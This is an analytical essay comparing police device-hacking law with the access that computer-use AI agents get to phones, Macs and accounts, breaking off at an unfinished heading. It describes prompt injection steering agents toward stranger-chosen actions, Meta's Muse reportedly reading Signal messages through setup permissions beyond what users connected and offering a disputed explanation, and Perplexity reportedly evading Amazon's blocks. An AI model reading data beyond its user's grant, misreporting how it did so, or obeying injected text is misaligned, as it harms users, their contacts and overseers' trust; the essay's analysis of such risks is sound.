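# Lessons from device-hacking law for limiting what computer-use AI agents may access

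## Police device hacking and computer-use agents: what each can reach

In device hacking, a state authority remotely, and usually secretly, enters a phone or computer using software or a security flaw. Police use it to read messages, copy files and sometimes listen through a suspect's microphone. Germany, Austria, France, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union have all addressed it in statutes, court rulings or official inquiries. A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer, browser, phone or account as a person would. It works for the user, who normally installed it on purpose. But both kinds of software can reach the same messages, files and accounts, and device-hacking law is one of the few bodies of law that address in detail what a program with that reach may access.

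### Why police turned to hacking

Police used to listen to suspects by tapping their telephone lines. *The Law of the Trojan Horse* (Haber, 2024) traces how they came to use malware. People moved from phone calls to texts, emails and messaging apps, and many of those services adopted encryption, which stops outsiders from reading a message in transit. Police complained that they were "going dark". They turned to the devices on which people write and read messages, because the messages have to be readable there.

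The best-known tool is Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. *Spyware-Based Searches for Domestic Criminal Law Enforcement* (Berger, 2026) explains that early versions needed the target to click a malicious link or download an infected file. More recent versions exploit flaws unknown to the software industry and work without the target doing either. Once installed, Pegasus reportedly has near-total control of the phone.

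Such a program is usually called spyware. In *The Fight to Protect Our Phones*, a report from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Villegas Bravo and Butler define spyware as software that gives remote access to a device without the consent or knowledge of its owner, user or administrator. They distinguish it from the extraction kits that police plug into a phone they have seized. Those kits typically require physical access to the phone, and their makers deny that the kits can extract data continuously. Spyware can stay on a device, and Villegas Bravo and Butler cite documented monitoring that lasted more than 260 days.

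It is hard to know how often police hack devices. Haber reports that in the United States, the available data suggest they do so rarely, almost always to investigate child sexual abuse material on the dark web, and often only to identify and locate a suspect. Israeli police, by contrast, used Pegasus systematically against many sorts of suspects, under secret court orders and a wiretap law that was not written for such a tool.

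### Four levels of capability

Berger divides the powers of Pegasus into three. It can follow live communications, and it can search stored data, including photos, notes and messages from long before the infection. It can also switch on sensors such as the microphone and camera to observe the room the phone is in. Villegas Bravo and Butler list what amounts to a fourth power, control of the device, which lets the operator, for example, disable security features, alter settings or fabricate information. The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, had already described most of these powers in 2008, when it said infiltration could be used to monitor a system's use, read its storage and even operate it remotely.

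The levels matter because the law has tended to develop separately for each. Berger argues that in the United States live communications belong under the federal wiretap statute and stored data under the ordinary rules for searches, while a hijacked camera is closest to a hidden camera in someone's home. He admits that each of these analogies is contestable. Some material, such as an unsent draft or a conversation with an AI chatbot, doesn't fit clearly into either of the first two levels.

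### Source interception and remote search

A warrant is a written authorisation, normally from a judge, that permits a particular search and sets its limits. Berger gives the example of a warrant to use spyware to search a phone's photo album. The police could technically open everything else on the phone, but may lawfully look only at the album.

Villegas Bravo and Butler disagree with Berger about whether such a limit can hold. They think nobody can draft a specific enough warrant for software that collects all the data on a device. Berger regards spyware as a set of separate functions, which courts can permit or refuse one by one. The answer depends largely on the tool. If it can only collect everything, the limit rests entirely on the warrant's wording and the officers' conduct.

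German law tries to use the hacking software itself to set some of the limits on what police can reach. It has two categories of device hacking, and *1 BvR 180/23* (2025), a ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), sets out the statutory text of both.

Source interception (*Quellen-TKÜ*) covers only communications. The police enter the device to record messages or calls in unencrypted form. *Ruling on State Trojans*, from the German internet industry association eco, describes this as reading the communication on the device before it is encrypted. An extended version also covers messages stored on the device, but only those that the police could have intercepted in transit, in encrypted form, from the date of the order onwards. The statute requires a technical guarantee that the tool can record nothing else. The tool may make only the changes to the device that are necessary to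 collect the data.

In a remote search (*Online-Durchsuchung*), the police may enter the system and collect data from it generally (old photos, notes and documents, for example), not just communications. This requires suspicion of an offence on a list of "especially serious" crimes, whereas source interception requires suspicion of only a "serious" one. The 2025 ruling kept both powers but narrowed the list of offences for source interception. It also found a formal defect in the remote-search provision, which stays in force until the legislature fixes it.

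The break-in may be identical in the two cases, but they differ in what data the tool is able and allowed to collect afterwards. An agent's permissions raise the same question of what data it can and may collect.

### How a computer-use agent works

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools in a loop on a person's behalf. A tool might be an email search, a command line, a browser or the whole desktop.

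Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation for developers, describes the loop by which a model operates a desktop computer. A program sends the model the user's request, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop, and a list of 17 actions it can choose from, including taking a screenshot, zooming, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and waiting. The model replies with one or more actions, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a screenshot. The program carries them out and sends back the results. A screenshot comes back as an image of the full display, which the model uses to choose its next actions. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting any more actions, or after a maximum number of rounds.

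The model acts on the machine only through an intermediate program, which does the clicking. That program is a natural place for a check because it can refuse an action or ask the user first.

Agents that read files follow the same pattern, except that the model receives text instead of an image. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, and in similar agents. The program adds each result to a running list of messages and sends the list to the model again at the next step. A letter that the agent opened early in a task can therefore still be in the model's input many steps later, even if the rest of the task has nothing to do with it.

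Screenshots have a similar problem, because a picture of the full display captures everything on it. The version of Anthropic's agent that runs on a user's own Mac reduces the problem somewhat. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, it hides other visible apps while the agent works and keeps the user's terminal window out of the screenshots.

### Three routes to the data

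An agent gets access most directly through operating-system permissions. On a Mac, Anthropic's agent needs the Accessibility permission to click, type and scroll, and the Screen Recording permission to see the display. A permission's name is a poor guide to what it gives access to. Google's *Gemini for macOS* tells users to enable Accessibility so that the Gemini assistant can read full browser pages and all the files in a shared folder. The broadest permission is Full Disk Access, which Apple describes as access to all files on the Mac, including backups and data from Mail, Messages and Safari. In October 2026, Apple announced that it would make this permission harder to grant. Gruber (2026) reproduces the statement in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, and Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, connects it to a disputed claim about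 Meta's Muse agent.

A developer can add its own permissions on top of the operating system's. Anthropic's Mac agent asks the user to approve each app once per session. It shows an extra warning for apps with wide reach, such as Finder, which could let it read or write any file. The agent can view browsers and trading platforms but not control them.

An access token is a digital credential that an online service issues to a program so that the program can use an account without the user's password. The program can then reach data that may never have been on the user's device. TechSpot's *Gemini for macOS* describes how Google's Gemini Spark links a Mac to Google Workspace, the company's office suite, and can build a budget spreadsheet from invoices saved on the computer. OpenClaw-style agents need both local files and account credentials for the services they use, so Pirch and colleagues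 call them a prime target for compromise.

The remaining route is a browser session that is already logged in. After a login, a website leaves a small file called a cookie in the browser, and the site then treats anyone using that browser as the account holder. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops through its customers' accounts. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives the example of an agent that opens several vendors' portals, reads each invoice and fills in a spreadsheet. Anthropic lets the user approve all actions on a site for a whole session. The side panel has a looser default mode, which Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* calls "Automatically approve". In this mode, the agent works continuously, with a safety review of each action, and pauses only when something needs the user's approval.

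A separate browser limits this access. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* describes one that starts without the user's tabs, passwords or sessions. Users can copy login cookies into it one site at a time, but the default settings exclude banking, email and single sign-on, which opens many accounts with one login.

An agent could read the same email from the mail files on the disk, through a token for the mail account, or in an open webmail tab. If the user refuses it one of these routes, it may still be able to read the email by another.

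### Agents on the four levels

Commercial agents already reach most of what spyware reaches. *Google Brings Gemini Computer Use to Mac, Expanding Its AI Agent Capabilities* (Clarke, 2026) reported in November that Gemini can click through a Mac's apps and work with local files. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) describes the closest match to source interception, a ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages that searches old conversations, summarises group chats, and drafts and sends replies. The plugin leaves Apple's encryption intact because it works on the user's Mac, where the messages are already readable. The security expert Paul Walsh compared it to spyware for that reason. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout found the word "a little too strong", since the feature is off until the user turns it on.

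| Level | Police spyware | Current agents |
|---|---|---|
| Live communications | Calls and messages as they happen | New messages when the user asks about them (ChatGPT plugin, per Sataua) |
| Stored data | Files, photos, notes and messages, including older ones | Local files, connected accounts, years of messages |
| Sensors | Microphone, camera, location | Voice dictation (Gemini on Mac) |
| Control | Changing settings, disabling security, fabricating data | Clicking, typing, editing files, sending messages |

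Police hacking and computer-use agents differ most in their access to sensors. Digital Trends' *Gemini on Mac can now type what you say* describes dictation, which is very different from secretly recording a room. The difference in access to live communications is smaller than it appears. OpenAI says that ChatGPT opens Messages only when a request specifically calls for it, so it does not monitor conversations in the way spyware can. But the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied run in an endless loop and can start work when a message arrives or at a scheduled time. With the wrong permissions, this would come close to continuous monitoring.

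Agents go furthest in controlling the device. Their job is usually to change things on it, whereas for the German police such changes are a side effect that they must by law keep to a minimum.

### Least privilege and prompt injection

Least privilege is the security principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate it with a request to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. The developer of a conventional app can set its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, but the access an agent needs changes with each request the user types.

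Existing permissions are often too coarse to limit a program to the data it needs. Tsai (2026), a Mac developer, complains in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* that his spam filter needs only the user's mail, but Full Disk Access also grants it access to messages and browsing history. Anthropic's Mac agent tries its more precise tools first, starting with a purpose-built connection to the service and using screen control last. But a more precise tool doesn't always have narrower access. The command line, which comes second, can reach a great deal.

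Prompt injection is text placed in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic warns developers that its model sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even against the user's instructions. The company has trained the model to resist and scans screenshots for suspicious text, but it still advises keeping the agent away from sensitive data and actions. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same running context. By sending the right email, a stranger may therefore be able to make an agent do anything its user lets it do. Villegas Bravo and Butler count prompt injection among the ways of infecting a device. A hacker plants instructions that send the agent to a malicious website, which downloads spyware onto the user's device.

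## Why access to a whole device is treated as an intrusion in itself

Suppose the police plant spyware on a suspect's phone and remove it a week later without opening any files. Under German constitutional law, they have still interfered with the suspect's rights. This is much less clear under US law, because American courts have mostly protected the data rather than the device. The same question arises when an agent has access to a whole computer, even though it may never open most of what is on it.

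### The German IT-system right

In December 2006, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia amended the law on its domestic intelligence service to allow secret online searches of computers. Those who challenged the amendment included a journalist, a Left Party politician and Gerhart Baum, a former federal interior minister, according to *Germany*, an article from EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups. They won in February 2008, and the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a new fundamental right in its ruling.

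The court's official summary, *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008), calls it the right to protection of the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. The constitution doesn't name this right. The court derived it from the general right of personality, which rests on the articles about human dignity and the free development of one's personality. The court allows the authorities to secretly infiltrate a system only if there are factual indications of a specific danger to a person's life, limb or liberty, or to a public interest of exceptional weight.

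In *Trojaner II* (2025), the BVerfG explained how the newer right differs from two rights Germany already had. The secrecy of telecommunications protects messages in transit, but not once they have arrived and are stored on someone's phone. The right to informational self-determination lets people decide, in principle, who learns what about them. It protects them against the collection of their data, even in very large amounts, but doesn't deal specifically with what happens to a device when someone breaks into it.

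The IT-system right covers only systems that people use as their own and that can hold a large amount and variety of data about them, either alone or through their network connections. Access to the system must be able to give insight into essential parts of the person's life, or even a revealing picture of their personality. A phone or laptop clearly qualifies, but a digital kitchen timer presumably doesn't. Because the test is what the system *can* hold, a nearly empty laptop should qualify too.

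Confidentiality concerns who learns what is on the device, so an officer who reads a suspect's diary app has breached it. Integrity concerns whether the device still works as its owner set it up. An officer who installs a program that switches off a security feature has breached integrity, even if nobody reads anything afterwards. Someone who reads a message over the owner's shoulder breaches only confidentiality, because the phone is unchanged.

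Under the 2025 ruling, entering a system violates its integrity but only endangers the confidentiality of its data. Confidentiality is violated later, when the police collect something. The BVerfG describes the right as starting protection earlier, because access to a system already puts at risk everything stored on it or accessible from it. The phrase "accessible from it" matters for agents because it covers online accounts they can reach through a logged-in browser.

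German law therefore treats entry partly as a harm in itself and partly as a source of further danger, some of it from people other than the police. Because someone else could also use a hidden program on a phone, the statute on source interception requires the police to protect their tool against unauthorised use. They must also reverse their changes to the device automatically when they finish, as far as technically possible.

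### The American route

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Before deciding whether a search was reasonable, a court must decide whether the police conducted a search at all, which usually depends on whether they intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to search the digital contents of a phone they take from someone they have arrested. The police had long been able to search an arrested person's pockets without one, but the Court treated phones differently because they store "detailed information about all aspects of a person's life". The police could still take the phone without a warrant.

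*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to data held by a company. Phone carriers keep records of the cell towers a phone connects to, and these show roughly where its owner has been. Under an older rule, the third-party doctrine, people can lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with someone else, such as a bank. The Court refused to apply that rule to cell-tower records because they are so revealing and nobody really chooses to share them.

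The US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data about the phones near a place at a particular time. Theirs covered a radius of 150 metres, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.

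The data came from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes and could place it within 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous data on all the phones in the area, then two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

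The Court held, six to three, that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, replied that where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies whatever the quality or quantity of the information. She thought this made even more sense when the police can pick the hours they want from a database that covers everything.

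The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on, but the majority gave this little weight. Google prompted its users repeatedly and warned those with Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" unless they turned it on. Google didn't say in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the government might obtain the records. This part of the opinion is about police access and doesn't decide what a company may do with a user's permission. But it gives a reason to doubt that a tap on a setup screen shows that the user understood what they were allowing.

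The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. A federal appeals court must now decide whether each of the three steps was specific enough and rested on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Even a ruling against the warrant may not help Chatrie. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis from the University of North Carolina, the evidence will probably stand because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

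*Chatrie* brings American law somewhat closer to the German position, since even a small amount of data is now enough for a search. But the search in *Chatrie* took place when the police acquired the data. Google had already been storing it, and the Court did not hold that the police searched anyone merely by being able to demand it. Justice Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would have used a different test. He regarded the location records as Chatrie's own "papers and effects", a kind of electronic diary, but he also thought the search occurred when the police accessed and reviewed them.

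Since July 2025, Google has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Police who want it will presumably have to get it from the phone, which makes the rules on entering phones more important.

### Full Disk Access and the Muse dispute

Gruber argues that many Mac users don't realise how much Full Disk Access exposes because they are used to iPhones, where no permission lets an outside app read the owner's email or iMessages. They assume that Apple protects them on the Mac too, so they agree to every permission request.

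In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.* magazine, reported that Meta's Muse agent had read private messages on his Mac without his permission. According to Heer, Aten said he had explicitly declined to connect Apple's Messages app to Muse but later found the connection enabled in Muse's settings. Aten also said that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read the messages, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026).

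Meta denied it. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said that Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. A second Meta executive said that even a bug in Muse could not bypass these protections.

Two independent developers tested Meta's explanation and found it plausible. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added test code to his own Mac app and tried to open the Messages database, but macOS blocked it. When he tried to reach the database through Terminal, another app, macOS showed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Heer describes an attempt by Jeff Johnson to reproduce the events. Johnson concluded that if Muse really uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Heer thinks Aten may have turned the permission on and later turned it off. If Muse could still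 read the messages once the permission was off, macOS itself may have a security problem.

Nobody has established what happened. Muse's first explanation was that it had read Aten's notifications, but Reece is sure this was made up.

The evidence on a second case is better. Paul (2026) reported for Reuters, in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, that Muse had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The employee was sure she had never given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had access to notifications on Android phones by default.

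Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, by asking Muse to read Signal messages on several systems. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from notifications. On a Mac, it combined the accessibility and screenshot tools. In both cases it bypassed Meta's own tool for connecting apps and used permissions from its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026). Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

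These tests weaken the argument that Muse needs Full Disk Access to read private messages on a Mac. Reece and Johnson were looking at the Messages database, but a program that can capture the screen can read messages without it. The tests don't settle Aten's case, which concerned a different app.

Apple announced on 2 October that it would tighten Full Disk Access. It said that the permission largely bypasses the Mac's privacy controls so that backup apps can work, and that some developers were using it in ways users didn't fully understand. Apple promised to require "very explicit user action" and warned that the risks would grow as agents became more autonomous. It also said that when an agent reads a user's conversations, it harms the privacy of the other people in them.

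*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 17 November 2026) describes new controls in a test version of macOS 27.3. Apple split the Device Control and Data Access setting in two, separating ordinary accessibility features from the power to override system and app protections. Users can limit an app to particular folders or other apps, or make it ask every time. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is using the override to control another. Some testers dislike the indicator because they can't dismiss it, even for apps they trust.

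The changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that obtained broad access in September can keep that access even if it has never used it. Developers of backup and assistive apps can also apply to keep the old behaviour for new installations. Heer worries that Apple will exempt its own assistant, Siri, and so use privacy as a reason to hold back competitors. He thinks lawmakers should set these limits.

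### Is an unused permission a harm or a risk?

An agent might have Full Disk Access for a month and open only the spreadsheets its user asks for. The argument that this still harms the user starts with control. If a neighbour secretly copied your house key, you would object and probably change the lock, even if the neighbour had never come in, because you could no longer decide who can enter your home. Similarly, in the German court's view of integrity, the owner of a hacked phone has lost control of it, whatever the police go on to read.

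A rule about access is also easier to enforce than a rule about reading. It can be very hard to prove afterwards that a program read a particular file, as Aten's dispute shows, so a user may be unable to prove that a rule about reading applies. It is usually simpler to check what the program was able to open, although Aten and Meta disagreed about the settings too.

The argument for calling access to a whole device only a risk is that access alone doesn't mean anyone has learned anything about the user. A backup program has to read the whole disk, and its users want it to. If broad access were harmful in itself, the program would harm everyone who installed it, and just as much if its developer were careful as if they were careless. Risk can vary with the circumstances. An agent that might obey instructions hidden in a stranger's email is much more dangerous with Full Disk Access than a backup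 program is, even if neither has misused it.

The second view is more convincing for a permission that the user granted knowingly. The house-key example depends on secrecy, and giving a key to a friend who waters your plants does you no harm. Notification access that is on by default is closer to the copied key, as is a setup permission that an agent later uses to read an app the user never connected. Even a permission that the Mac's owner granted knowingly may look like a copied key to the friends whose messages are on it, because they didn't agree to anything.

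Whether unused access is a harm or only a risk, the danger begins when the user grants it, so both views support limiting an agent's access at that point. They disagree about whether the user still has a complaint, after revoking access, about the month in which the agent opened only spreadsheets. The user does if the unused access was itself a harm, but if it was only a risk, revoking it is enough.

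## Whether limits on police hacking fit an agent the user has invited

Device-hacking law offers a ready-made set of limits on access, but legislators and judges designed them for police who break in. An agent's user has let it in. The argument for borrowing the limits anyway has four steps:

1. Police spyware and computer-use agents both gain broad access to a personal device.
2. Both can do more there than their task needs.
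3. The legal limits on police hacking respond to that excess, and not only to the state's power to coerce people.
4. So the same limits suit agents.

The first two steps are factual, but the third is more contentious because it implies that rules made for an unwilling suspect also make sense for a customer who has invited the agent.

### Access beyond the task

Spyware gives police access to the whole device, whereas an agent can access only what its user allows. That can be a small amount, as when the user runs the agent in a separate browser that starts without any logins. The argument applies only weakly to an agent set up like that.

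But popular features often need much more. OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages, which the company announced on 20 August 2026, needs three Mac permissions, according to Sataua: AppleScript (which lets one program give commands to another), Accessibility and Full Disk Access. Full Disk Access reaches far beyond Messages. Proton, a Swiss company that sells a rival assistant, says that no technical limit on the Mac confines ChatGPT to Messages, and that a later update could start using the rest of the access without a new prompt. Apple's newer controls may eventually change this.

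An assistant looking up the date of a dinner doesn't need its user's tax form, even if the user may ask about the form tomorrow. A defender of broad access could argue that a general assistant has no fixed task, so access to both isn't excessive. That is a fair description of what the assistant may need over a year, but it needs much less for any one request. Similarly, police who have a warrant for a photo album and later decide they want the emails are expected to get fresh authorisation. The difficulty is that an assistant that asks for fresh authorisation all day is annoying, and its user may start approving everything without reading the requests.

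### Which limits depend on coercion

The main objection to the third step is that the reasons for limiting police hacking may not apply to an agent the user has invited. In police hacking, the state enters a device secretly and against the owner's will, and it can use what it finds to imprison the owner. An agent works for the user, who has consented and can revoke access at any time, and nobody faces punishment.

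One test of whether a rule fits is whether it would still make sense if the phone's owner had agreed to the search. In Germany, the police need suspicion of a listed offence before they may use source interception. This requirement loses its point when the owner consents, so it shouldn't apply to an assistant opening its user's email. Prior approval by a judge also loses much of its purpose, because the judge partly stands in for an owner whom the police can't ask without revealing the search, and an agent can ask its user directly.

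The German rules on the tool itself restrict what it can record and change and who else can use it. They pass the test because someone who had willingly let an investigator read their messages would still want these limits. Software with deep access can collect too much or be used by someone unauthorized, even if the user invited it.

The argument therefore works for part of device-hacking law. It seems that nobody needs a police statute to discover these rules, because least privilege already recommends them. The statute's advantage is that people have had to define the rules precisely and argue about them in court.

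### What the user agreed to

Police law also covers searches that people agree to. In the United States, officers don't need a warrant if the person consents, but they may search only what the consent covers. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what a reasonable person would have understood from the conversation with the officer. A driver had let an officer search his car for drugs, and the Court decided that his consent included opening a paper bag on the floor. The Court thought that consent to search a trunk would probably not cover breaking open a locked briefcase inside it.

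Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date of a dinner with Anna. By the same test, the request plausibly covers the user's messages with Anna and perhaps the calendar, but not those with the user's doctor. The Mac permission covers all of them, so it is a poor record of what the user agreed to.

Users also can't foresee what an agent will open, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT opens Messages only on request works well when the request is about one contact. But if a user asks which of yesterday's messages still need an answer, an example Proton gives, the agent would presumably have to look through every conversation active that day.

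Prompt injection can make an agent follow a stranger's instructions instead of its user's, and anyone who has the user's phone number can send such instructions in a text. OpenAI's main protection applies to sending messages. By default, the user must approve each message and its recipients, as iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) explains. The user can also choose "Always allow sending to this chat", which removes that final check for the conversation. Neither setting limits which messages the agent reads.

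OpenAI has acknowledged a problem with the approval step, but reports of it differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* describes a defect that lets certain tasks disable the prompt. iClarified reports that when a task has approval prompts turned off, Messages may be unable to show the confirmation it needs to send, which sounds more like a message getting stuck than one going out unapproved. OpenAI's suggested workaround, switching to a mode that asks for approval, fits iClarified's version better.

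The objection that no punishment follows is harder to answer. No one goes to prison because an assistant reads the wrong conversation, so rules that keep trials fair have no direct equivalent. But the data may still reach the police. The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that copies on another company's servers could become a "side door" around encryption for hackers, insiders or law enforcement. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping the desktop app's conversations on the Mac unless the user chooses to store them in the cloud.

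Unlike a suspect who doesn't know about police spyware, a user can revoke an agent's access. But revocation mostly protects data the agent hasn't yet collected. Proton says that deleted chats can take up to 30 days to disappear from OpenAI's servers, and that nobody can undo training on content OpenAI has already used. Proton also advises users to turn off Full Disk Access whenever they aren't using the plugin, but few will probably remember to.

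Consent therefore greatly strengthens the agent's case, but it covers the user's request better than the agent's full access. An American court has given more support to the objection that the agent simply serves the user.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, called the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. The law firm WSGR reports the appeals court's description of how it works. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

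Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorise AI products in its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant through a user-agent string, a short text that tells a website what software is visiting. Amazon then tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. It alleged that Perplexity updated Comet specifically to get around the blocks (Cotter, *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI*, 2026). Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

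Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show under the federal law that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

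On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to win because the Assistant entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which concerned a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. There, the appeals court held that once Facebook revoked its permission, the service needed authorisation from both Facebook and its users.

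The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way and certify that it had complied. Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but granted a seven-day pause. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that further stays kept the ban from ever taking effect.

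On 4 August, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, traces the ruling to the word "accesses" in the federal statute, which the panel took to mean entering a computer system. The panel first found that Perplexity didn't enter Amazon's computers itself, because Perplexity's servers communicated only with the user's machine.

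The panel next considered whether Perplexity entered by using the Assistant as a tool. It held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity didn't enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Assistant couldn't be the one who accessed Amazon either, because the statute applies to people and the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced".

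The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although California's statute defines access more broadly. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its worry that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product.

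The panel said that *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter because the earlier court had assumed that the service accessed Facebook and had spent most of its analysis on authorisation. The panel also considered a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but neither company's servers communicated directly with the website.

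On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which agents enter their systems (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The August ruling stands, and the case goes back to the lower court.

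### What the ruling leaves open

The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking statutes on the evidence so far. It said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. It left open claims under other laws, and whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that counts as entering Amazon's servers.

This last point could matter soon because agents are moving off users' computers and onto their makers' servers, as Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. A court might treat such an agent differently from Comet even if the user gave both the same instruction.

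The digital-rights group EFF, whose explanation of Comet the court praised, welcomed the ruling because users operate the tool. McCarthy (2026) also welcomed it in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. But in comments on that post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. If the user is the one who accesses a site, the user may be liable when the agent goes somewhere it shouldn't, which is a reason to want tighter limits on the agent.

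The ruling supports the view that an agent serves its user, but only in a dispute with a website that wants to keep the agent out. Amazon wasn't complaining on behalf of customers whose agents had read too much, so the panel didn't have to decide how far a customer's permission extends or what Perplexity may do with the screenshots.

The CFAA may not help such a customer anyway. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because liability under the statute depends on whether someone may enter that part of the system, regardless of their reason. If the same reasoning applied to a Mac, an agent with Full Disk Access might be free, under this statute, to open any file for any reason. The limits on police hacking address this gap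 more directly because what officers may take depends on the particular investigation.

### The other people in the messages

The user's consent least justifies access to other people's data on the device. A person who installs the Messages plugin approves its access, but the people who wrote the messages don't. Walsh told Sataua that his contacts would never learn that he had let a third party into the app. The Next Web points out that a single member of a group chat can expose the whole conversation. If the user is a lawyer, the exposed messages might include a client's texts, a problem that Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?* raises.

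The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, thinks this is mainly a matter of trust between people, since your contacts could always take screenshots of your messages and store them with a cloud provider. Walsh distinguishes a person who breaks your trust with a screenshot from one who gives a company access to the conversation.

The Foundation is right that senders never had a guarantee of privacy. But someone taking a screenshot has usually chosen a particular message, whereas an agent can search years of messages to answer one vague question, and the user may not know which ones it read.

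It is also unclear how much of a conversation leaves the Mac. OpenAI says the plugin runs locally and stores message content locally by default. The Next Web notes that a model has to summarise the messages, and that OpenAI's release notes don't specify which parts are sent elsewhere for processing. Some processing may happen off the Mac even if the stored copy stays there.

### One-party and all-party consent

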